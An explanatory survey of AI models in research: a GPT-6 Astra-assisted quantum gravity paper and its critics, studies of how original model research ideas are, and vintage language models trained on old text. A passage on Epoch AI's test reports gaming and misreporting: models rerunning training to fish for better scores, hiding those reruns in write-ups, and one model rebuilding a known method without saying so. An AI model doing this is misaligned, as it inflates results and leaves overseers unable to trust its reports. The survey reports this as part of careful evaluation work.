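In physics, an AI has taken part in building a theory. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and physicists have been trying for about a century to reconcile it with quantum mechanics. On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), an 83-page paper that proposes a way to reconcile the two. According to Faisal's *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (2026), he is a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team.

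The theory divides spacetime into causal diamonds, each containing every event that a signal could reach on its way from one event to a later one. Two cones of light form each diamond's boundary. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026) explains that Chandrasekaran puts all the information about gravity on these cones, applies quantum theory there, and then rejoins the diamonds along their edges. The paper claims to get finite answers where the usual calculations give infinite ones, and to derive the entropy of black holes.

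OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, publicly praised the paper. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity.

General relativity allows only certain starting conditions, and on a cone of light the equations for these conditions become simple enough to solve exactly. Chandrasekaran solves them before bringing in quantum theory. Oppenheim thinks this classical step looks sound, but there is more than one way to do it, and different choices would almost certainly lead to different quantum theories.

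Oppenheim's other objections are more serious. A theory of gravity must give the same physics whatever coordinates someone uses to label spacetime. The paper adopts this as an axiom, but Oppenheim says it never shows that its axioms are consistent or that any theory satisfies them. Its argument that ordinary gravity emerges at large scales depends on an energy operator that the paper never constructs. Its entropy calculation doesn't count the microscopic states of a black hole, and relies on a claim of finiteness whose proof is circular.

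Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. They listed 21, and reported that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail, so their count is weaker evidence than the objections he makes himself. He has a rival theory of gravity, but his objections are specific enough for other physicists to check even if they don't favor his theory.

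The acknowledgements credit GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several calculations and proofs over months of exchanges, which used some 400 million tokens. The direction of the research was probably Chandrasekaran's. In 2023, long before the model existed, he co-wrote a paper on an algebraic approach to gravity with Roberto Longo, Geoffrey Penington and Edward Witten. Oppenheim also places the new theory within canonical quantisation, a programme whose original version stalled in the 1980s. Even if the theory survived Oppenheim's objections, it would therefore be better evidence that a model can carry out difficult derivations than that it can think of a new physical principle.

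Physicists have no equivalent of Lean that could settle the dispute. A proof checker could confirm that Chandrasekaran's conclusions follow from his axioms, but not that the axioms describe nature. Oppenheim therefore expects more false alarms, and suggests that physicists should agree on tests that any candidate theory of quantum gravity should pass, such as whether it reduces to general relativity where quantum effects are negligible.

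## How original is the research that models propose and carry out outside mathematics?

Most scientists, including physicists, have no proof checker for their theories. A biologist or machine-learning researcher who gets an idea from a model has to judge whether it is new and worth pursuing, and may then spend months on experiments to find out whether it works. Models' ideas have looked considerably more original when people judged them on paper than when somebody carried them out.

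### Ideas that looked better on paper

The best-known comparison of research ideas from models and experts is now mostly of historical interest. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language-processing researchers to each write one idea for better ways to prompt language models. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in one style, after which experts in a small test could not tell which ones people had written. In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers rated the model's ideas significantly more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

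The reviewers saw only the best of the model's output. The program generated 4,000 ideas per topic, and about 5% remained after Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates. The human writers, who had ten days and received $300, may also have kept their best ideas for themselves.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. They randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 model ideas, without telling anyone where an idea came from. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews. The table gives average scores out of 10.

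| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence that scores fell more for the model's ideas is much stronger, since the difference in decline was statistically significant on all four measures.

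The drop in effectiveness scores makes sense, because the first reviewers had to guess how well the ideas would work and the second group could see the results. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. If the second group had simply been stricter, the novelty score for human ideas would have fallen too, but it hardly changed. Perhaps a finished paper makes it easier to see how ordinary a method is, in which case the first reviewers had partly rated how novel the proposals sounded.

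### Hypotheses for other people's puzzles

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate models' ideas about problems they knew well. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, without its answer, and had 26 models propose hypotheses about these puzzles. The papers' authors then rated up to five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After discarding careless responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

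The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether people or models have better ideas. People and models do differ clearly in how often they propose a substantive null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent, for instance that a promising drug makes no difference to an illness. Only 0.8% of the human papers contained one, and every model proposed them far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, no model did.

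These hypotheses are so rare that a model could miss nearly all of them and still get good average ratings. But they often matter, since they contradict what researchers in a field expect. Bao and colleagues suspect that models have learned the patterns of a literature in which scientists seldom publish negative results.

The models did better on variety. Models that answer without reasoning first tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same puzzle, but the reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the human authors'.

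In the ratings, how likely scientists thought a hypothesis was to be true predicted their willingness to pursue it more than twice as strongly as how novel they thought it was. They were also keener on hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. An AI system that learned to propose hypotheses they like could therefore become less original.

### Do models explore widely?

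A model asked to invent something new may only vary something familiar. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tests for this with a task from psychology in which people describe a creature from another planet. Most people imagine an animal with legs, a head and matching left and right sides. Three language models score each description on ten features, giving a point for each feature that differs in kind from that of a typical Earth animal. For movement, a creature that rolls gets a point, but one that walks on six legs does not. With a plain prompt, each of the ten models tested had a higher average score than a group of 100 people.

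This is weak evidence about research, because research ideas have to work and nothing required the imaginary creatures to be viable. Features that a description leaves out score zero, so longer descriptions tend to score higher. The human participants spent a median of 11 minutes on the task and were paid about £1. The highest overall score went to Ministral 3 14B, a small open model, and the lowest to OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Luna.

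With real research topics, people came out ahead. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, using five language models and five set-ups that ranged from a single prompt to teams of competing agents. Each idea started from five related papers, and every set-up asked for novelty. To compare ideas, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The breadth of a collection of $n$ ideas is the average distance between two of them:

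$$\text{breadth}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos\theta_{ij}\right)$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the embeddings of ideas $i$ and $j$. If all the ideas were the same, the breadth would be zero.

| | Models' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

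The second row exaggerates the contrast. Tang and Yang compared the models' ideas with later human papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. A human paper may cite a starting paper only in passing and build on something quite different.

The third row is a strange test of originality, because an idea that almost nobody else has had would score badly on it, but it helps to interpret the second row. One set-up, whose prompt asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before", produced ideas that were nearly as far from the starting papers as people's were. But those ideas covered only 25.0% of the next year's common keywords, compared with 37.7% for the human papers, so they mostly didn't go in the direction the field took.

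The models' narrower range of ideas is harder to dismiss. Ideas from different models were also closer together than the human papers were, so the gap is not only a result of comparing a single model with thousands of research teams. The use of small open models, which made up four of the five, does not seem to explain it either, because GPT-5.4, the strongest model, had the narrowest range. Mathematics was the only field in which the models' ideas were not narrower.

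Bao and colleagues' reasoning models may have matched humans in variety because they received a puzzle, whereas Tang and Yang's models also had to choose the question. If this explains the difference, models' ideas vary less when they choose questions than when they suggest answers.

Giving a model papers to read also affects how varied its ideas are. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 machine-learning ideas, some from a topic alone and others from a topic and eight papers. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas based on the topic alone. But pooling ideas from different sets of papers increased diversity for four of the five methods of choosing the papers.

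People can also search deliberately for ideas that a field is likely to miss. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks. They trained one model to score whether a combination of blocks makes sense, and another to score how likely existing researchers are to think of it. They then chose 300 combinations with high scores from the first model and low scores from the second. These were more varied than those Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked, and human raters liked them as much as those from the best competing method. Some of the narrowness therefore comes from how people use the models.

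### Research with a score to improve

Models can carry out their own research ideas if the experiments can run on a computer. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, six models each proposed 100 successive changes to a program that trains a small language model, and the system kept the changes that helped. The study measures novelty in three ways.

Suppose a model sets the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.03 and later tries 0.04. The second change is new by the exact-match measure, because the run had not used 0.04 before, but not by the variable-level measure, because the run had already changed the learning rate. The remaining measure counts an idea as new if the model's written reasoning doesn't attribute it to an outside source.

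| | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that helped | 22% | 28% |
| New by exact match | 84% | 96% |
| New variable or combination | 22% | 48% |
| No source named in the reasoning | 85% | 94% |

The last row is a poor guide to whether an idea is new to the world, since a model can use a well-known technique without citing its source. The exact-match measure is too easy to satisfy, because any untried number counts.

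The variable-level measure is more informative. Changes to a new variable or combination made up 37% of the attempts and produced 62.8% of the total improvement. GPT-5.5 had the highest proportion of helpful changes but the lowest proportion of new directions, and at one point it adjusted the same settings 13 times in a row. Models that tried more directions generally improved the program more, though with only six models this correlation could be due to chance.

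Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. The models had to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work on a specialised chip. The main result compares improvements over an existing method:

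$$\text{share of gain}=\frac{\text{score of the model's method}-\text{baseline score}}{\text{SDPO's score}-\text{baseline score}}$$

Any method that raised the score would count, so a model didn't have to rediscover SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and for the same running time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

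Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. This can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Both models did this deliberately, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

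Two newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such a method. Even so, neither matched it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results.

### Research without a score

Much research has no agreed measure of success, and researchers must decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The first was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The second was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that new data differs from its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000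 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both papers' overall scores were clear rejections, but originality was each paper's highest or joint-highest mark. The reviewers also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong mainly in what they did with these hypotheses.

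The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the first results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

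The agents also made poor use of good criticism. Another copy of the model reviewed their drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed to change the experiments, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Two papers are also a very small sample. But nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

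They found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results, whereas Epoch AI's test had misleading reruns. An obvious explanation is that the agents had no score to inflate.

### Why novelty is hard to score

Unfamiliar wording can make an old idea look new. Some automatic measures of novelty count the short sequences of words that haven't appeared before, so such wording raises the score. Bao and colleagues warn that people may also mistake an unfamiliar phrase for an original thought. Si and colleagues' 2024 study put every idea into the same style, which removed differences in tone but wouldn't necessarily have removed an impressive new name for an old method.

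Earlier work that a reviewer doesn't know about has the same effect. Nguyen, who had spent months on his question, recognised that the agent's paper on tables largely repeated two earlier studies. Someone with only general knowledge of the field might have given it more credit. In the study where the ideas were carried out, reviewers rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.2 out of 5 on average. AI write-ups can make this worse. Owen and Bye found that both models barely acknowledged existing work, even where their reasoning showed they had built on it.

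Language models would be cheaper judges, but they agree only weakly with experts. Bao and colleagues compared three models' ratings with the scientists', and no correlation exceeded 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists'. The models gave almost every idea a fairly good score, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. The models also favoured ideas from other models. On a nine-point scale for novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the human authors' hypotheses 4.36.

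The reviewing model in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected every draft, which seems to contradict this, but it had a conference review form and instructions to act as a qualified referee. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it could have recognised a good one.

Models that judge the novelty of research ideas often explain their judgments better than they grade the ideas. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) asked six leading models to assess ideas that experts had already graded from 1 to 5 for novelty. The models' explanations included most of the experts' points, but their grades were mostly in the middle. Schopf and colleagues then trained probes to predict the experts' grades from the activations of smaller open models. On a measure out of 100 that gives each grade equal weight, a small Gemma model with a probe scored 24.4, compared with 17.1 for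 the best of the leading models. The probe's score is still poor, but it suggests that models have some information about novelty that their grades don't reflect.

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, avoid asking anyone to rate novelty. They measure how much help a model needs to arrive at an idea that people published later. The model asks multiple-choice questions and gives each possible answer a probability, and a second model that knows the idea picks the right answers. An answer with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. In their illustration, a model that gives "computer vision" a probability of 30% as the field of the idea pays 1.74 bits when that turns out to be right. If the total cost is $K$ bits, the chance that the model would reach the idea with no help is at least

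$$2^{-K}$$

This method is similar to how Timothy Gowers measured the difficulty of the unit distance disproof, by the length of the hints an expert would need. For 87 papers from May to September 2026, the median was 69.9 bits for Claude Fable 5.1 and 102.4 bits for GLM 5.3, an open model. Combining Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reduced the median to 55.8 bits.

A figure of 69.9 bits means that the model has at least about a one in $10^{21}$ chance of producing the paper's idea. The true chance may be much higher because there can be many routes to the same idea. A model could also produce excellent ideas without ever producing the one in a particular paper. The method is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is original. It still needs a language model to judge whether two ideas are essentially the same, but that is easier than judging whether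 an idea is new.

### What newer models do better

Engineering is no longer the main obstacle. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Before the experiments, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Newer models also make bolder changes when they have a score to improve. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares models on how fast they can train an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule, whereas Fable introduced new ideas. But these ideas may be new only to the task. The AI company Prime Intellect ran similar tests without internet access on models including Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.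 It found large differences in how well the models chose and interpreted experiments, but no fundamentally new method.

Wang and colleagues compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors. They found that when the models had no papers to read, the newer ones produced slightly more diverse ideas, but the average quality of those ideas was slightly lower. The changes differed between model families.

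Open-ended research was still difficult for models in November 2026. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a test with 25 machine-learning challenges, in which agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

### Why have models done better in mathematics?

While these agents struggled, AI systems were settling famous mathematical problems. Part of the contrast comes from how people chose the examples. AI companies announced the problems their systems had solved, often with stronger models than the public could use. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues chose a few tasks in advance and reported the results, good or bad. But differences between models can't explain the whole contrast, because Claude Fable 5 helped find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and then failed to improve on the existing method in Epoch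 AI's test.

The ease of checking is a better explanation. A calculation can settle whether a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture works, and it gives the same result every time. Testing a training method takes hours of computing and gives a result that varies by chance. A model therefore gets fewer attempts, learns less from each and may mistake luck for progress. Models also do better on quick tasks, such as speeding up an image classifier, which supports this explanation. But it doesn't fully explain Epoch AI's result, because the models there had a clear score and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

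The time and money that experiments take must matter in fields where each one lasts months. In a biology laboratory, a model can't test 10,000 ideas to find one good one, as it might with attempted proofs. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study finished with time and money left, so a lack of either wasn't what stopped them.

A third explanation, weak judgement about which ideas deserve more work, fits those agents better. A famous mathematical problem comes with a precise statement of what would settle it, but in open-ended research an agent has to decide that itself. It also has to decide whether a disappointing result means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small. Fable 5.1, for example, tried SDPO and dropped it, even though the method was already known to work.

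This kind of judgement may be partly learnable. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on scientists' ratings of hypotheses. When predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher, it did up to 27% better than leading judge models, and it agreed with the scientists more often than reviewers agreed with each other. However, the scientists rated the ideas before anyone had tested them, and Si and colleagues found that such ratings poorly predicted how projects turned out. To learn which ideas are worth pursuing, a model would probably need many examples of ideas that people carried out, including failures, which researchers seldom publish.

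## Could a model that knew only the past make a discovery that came later?

It can take years to find out whether a new scientific idea is any good. People already know which old ideas turned out to be right, but a modern language model has been trained on text about those too. Some researchers therefore train models only on text from before a discovery and test whether the models can make it.

### The 1911 test and the Einstein test

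In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

A system with this cutoff would start with much of Einstein's own work. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and two years later he realised that someone in a small closed room couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. In 1911 he used this idea to work out how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight that passes close to its edge. His finished theory doubled the angle:

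$$\alpha_{1911}=\frac{2GM}{c^2R}\approx0.87'',\qquad \alpha_{1915}=\frac{4GM}{c^2R}\approx1.75''$$

Here $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius, $G$ is the gravitational constant, $c$ is the speed of light, and $''$ means arcseconds (3,600 to a degree). The angle doubles because, in general relativity, the Sun curves space as well as time. The system would therefore have to include the curvature of space, and an examiner could check whether it got the larger angle.

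In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) had already described a more general test for any insight that transformed a field at a clear point in time. They prefer examples from physics and mathematics, where experts can show that two theories are equivalent even if they look different. They exclude discoveries made by luck, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search.

Hassabis's cutoff is meant to stop a system from recalling the answer. Benrimoh and colleagues add other controls. The developers must specify their system before a committee reveals which discovery it has chosen, so they can't tailor the system to it. Historians of science write questions based on what puzzled people at the time, without suggesting the answer or even that there is one. A separate team supplies the results of any experiment the system requests, if people could have done it in that period.

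It is hard to write test questions that don't reveal part of the answer. One example in *The Einstein Test* asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. It is a consequence of special relativity, so the question reveals part of the theory.

Benrimoh and colleagues also suggest giving partial credit to a system that comes close to the right value for something the theory predicts, such as an orbit. A system could get this right without the theory, though. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law allows. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that a tiny change to the law would fix this:

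$$F\propto\frac{1}{r^{2.00000016}}$$

Hall's formula matches Mercury's orbit but doesn't explain it, and it doesn't predict the correct bending of starlight. An examiner would therefore need to check several predictions together.

### Machina Mirabilis

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. The independent researcher Michael Hla built one called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity.

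Hla first trained a network with 3.29 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then trained it further on old physics texts, after filtering out anachronisms, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Finally, he used reinforcement learning, with a modern language model judging the answers. In one version, the model received evidence nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain and had to work out why, according to Hla's description on Hugging Face, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*.

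The filtering was imperfect. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* on Hugging Face, Hla says his standard base model "includes some post-1900 data" and describes a stricter version he trained without it.

The model's best-known near miss concerns the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to 张, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Einstein's 1905 explanation was that light comes in packets, each with energy

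$$E=h\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the light's frequency and $h$ is Planck's constant. This explains why faint violet light can release electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. Independent pulses don't explain that unless their energy depends on the colour. The idea also has a precedent in the physics of the 1890s, when George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model may have borrowed a description of X-rays.

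For gravity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift. The thought experiment already contains the main insight of 1907, so an answer that linked gravity with acceleration would mostly show that the model had understood the prompt. 张 reports that the model usually failed, and that it imitated old texts more often than it understood how the phenomena were related.

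GPT-1900 was too weak to do much better. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested its base version on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It scored 36.7% on the easier set and 23.9% on the harder one, compared with about 25% for guessing. The questions' modern wording may have lowered its scores. However, the model can also handle only about 1,500 words at a time, including its own reasoning, which leaves little room to develop a theory.

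Small models can also come close to a discovery by chance. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a network with 110 million parameters that occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, even after training on astronomy that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It wrote this more often before that training, so it evidently hadn't reached the idea by reasoning about the astronomy. To interpret a near miss, researchers need to know how often the model produces similar statements without having been trained on the evidence.

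### Python for a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger vintage model called talkie. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter, but the results they report are for programming.

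Researchers showed vintage models of various sizes some functions in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models improved slowly with size but did far worse than identical networks trained on web text. Every correct program the vintage models wrote was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

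In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy". The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understands inverse functions. It might, but trying small edits at random could also work. If a model makes the right edit in only 2% of its attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 is

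$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$$

The success rate would therefore be more informative than a single success. Still, no text from 1930 contains Python, so the model must have learned what it needed from the examples in the prompt.

### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues' description of vintage models as "contamination-free by construction" is reasonable for Python but not for history. An earlier, seven-billion-parameter version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and name some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

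A filter can miss a modern document with the wrong date or an old book with a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that newer systems for transcribing scanned pages, which are built on language models, tend to insert modern facts into the text.

Luo and colleagues measured such leaks while building TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They described historical events to several vintage models and asked what each event was and when it happened. An answer met the strict criterion if it gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed criterion didn't require the year.

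| Model (cutoff) | Events before cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (1930), base | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie (1930), post-trained | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913), base | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM (1913), post-trained | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (1900), post-trained | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The measured leakage is tiny, but it is probably an underestimate, because these models also failed to recall most events from before their cutoffs. A model that recalls 6% of those events would probably also miss most of the later ones that had leaked into its training data. The strict test, for example, found no leaks in talkie, although the model's makers had found some.

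Two of TypewriterLM's leaks were about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to the way libraries date journals and other series. The catalogue may give only the year a series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a nineteenth-century book.

This is a serious problem for the 1911 test because many scientific journals are very old. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, which began in 1665, published the measurements from the 1919 eclipse that made general relativity famous. A single misdated volume like that could reveal the theory to the model, even if the average rate of leakage is low.

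### Old text and modern teachers

A larger vintage model might do much better, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the ones that proved famous theorems in 2026.

Much of the old text is also in poor condition. When Levine and colleagues trained models on pages transcribed with conventional scanning software, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to 70%.

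Researchers also use modern models to teach vintage ones to answer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and talkie then trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Post-training is hard to avoid, since the table shows that talkie recalled about 12 times as many events with it as without it.

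TypewriterLM's makers tried to limit this influence. Each training answer contains only words from a particular old passage, plus common function words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and a language model filtered the larger set. A language model used as a judge can still steer the model being trained through the answers it rewards, even if it never mentions a later fact.

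For a test of discovery, a judge that knows the right theory is a bigger problem than one that prefers a modern style. Suppose that a vintage model writes 1,024 explanations of the photoelectric effect and a judge picks the one closest to Einstein's. The choice can supply up to

$$\log_2 1024=10\text{ bits}$$

of information about the answer, and reinforcement learning repeats this kind of choice many times. Hla's description of his model is of the version from step 385 of this training, when its score on a physics evaluation peaked, so the choice of version also depended on people who knew the answers. A fairer judge would reward clear reasoning and agreement with experiments known at the time, whichever theory the model proposed.

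The prompts may help even more. Hla had good reason to supply evidence, because a model trained only on text from before 1900 has no access to the detailed measurements of the photoelectric effect that Philipp Lenard published in 1902. His *GPT-1905*, on Hugging Face, describes a sibling model that was trained on about 40 billion tokens, including Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, and would need less help. But when a prompt pairs an experiment with the statement that current physics can't explain it, the model doesn't have to find the problem, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to decide which of many small discrepancies was worth years of work.

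### Disguising the discovery instead

Researchers could avoid these difficulties by disguising an old problem and giving it to a modern model. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested such a disguise on an OpenAI open model with 20 billion parameters. The model had to say which of two rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, was a reinterpretation. It was right 87% of the time with the original names, but 48% of the time when every name was replaced and only the equations and measures of fit remained. Guessing would score 50%, so the model had apparently been recognising the history.

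Relativity was the exception. The model chose it every time even without names, because the expression

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2}}$$

gives it away. The most famous discoveries are the ones people most want to use in such a test, and they are also the hardest to disguise.

### What would success or failure show?

Nearly all of Einstein's contemporaries would have failed the Einstein test. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how physicists responded when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887. Michelson and Lorentz were outstanding physicists who knew the result, but Michelson continued to believe in the ether, and Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in the direction they move, which would hide the effect of the Earth's motion.

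*Young Einstein* recounts that Planck and Robert Millikan both rejected Einstein's light quantum after he published it, although Millikan's 1916 measurements agreed very well with Einstein's predictions. A panel of the best experts of the period might therefore have failed a model that gave the right answer.

A model could also fail the 1911 test and still achieve something real. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a consistent theory of gravity that fitted special relativity. The theory was wrong, since it predicts that gravity doesn't bend starlight, but a model that invented it from what was known in 1911 would have done original theoretical physics. A better test would compare models with a range of physicists from the period, including those who made partial progress.

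Benrimoh and colleagues accept that failing the test wouldn't rule out future discoveries, because the system would have much less data than is available today. They still expect at least some superintelligent systems to pass, since people make discoveries after reading far less than a language model does. Zahavy (2026) is more pessimistic, and argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack the intuitive leap by which Einstein reached his starting assumptions from very little data.

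Success would be stronger evidence, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data and the prompt hadn't given away the idea. The number of wrong theories the model produced would also matter. If it proposes 1,000 theories and a modern physicist spots the right one, the physicist has done an important part of the work. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that discoveries and hallucinations are both absent from the training data, and argues that no boundary fully separates them. It is easy to get a model to say something new. For example, the model that Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained on text from 1800 to 1875 in *TimeCapsule* described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

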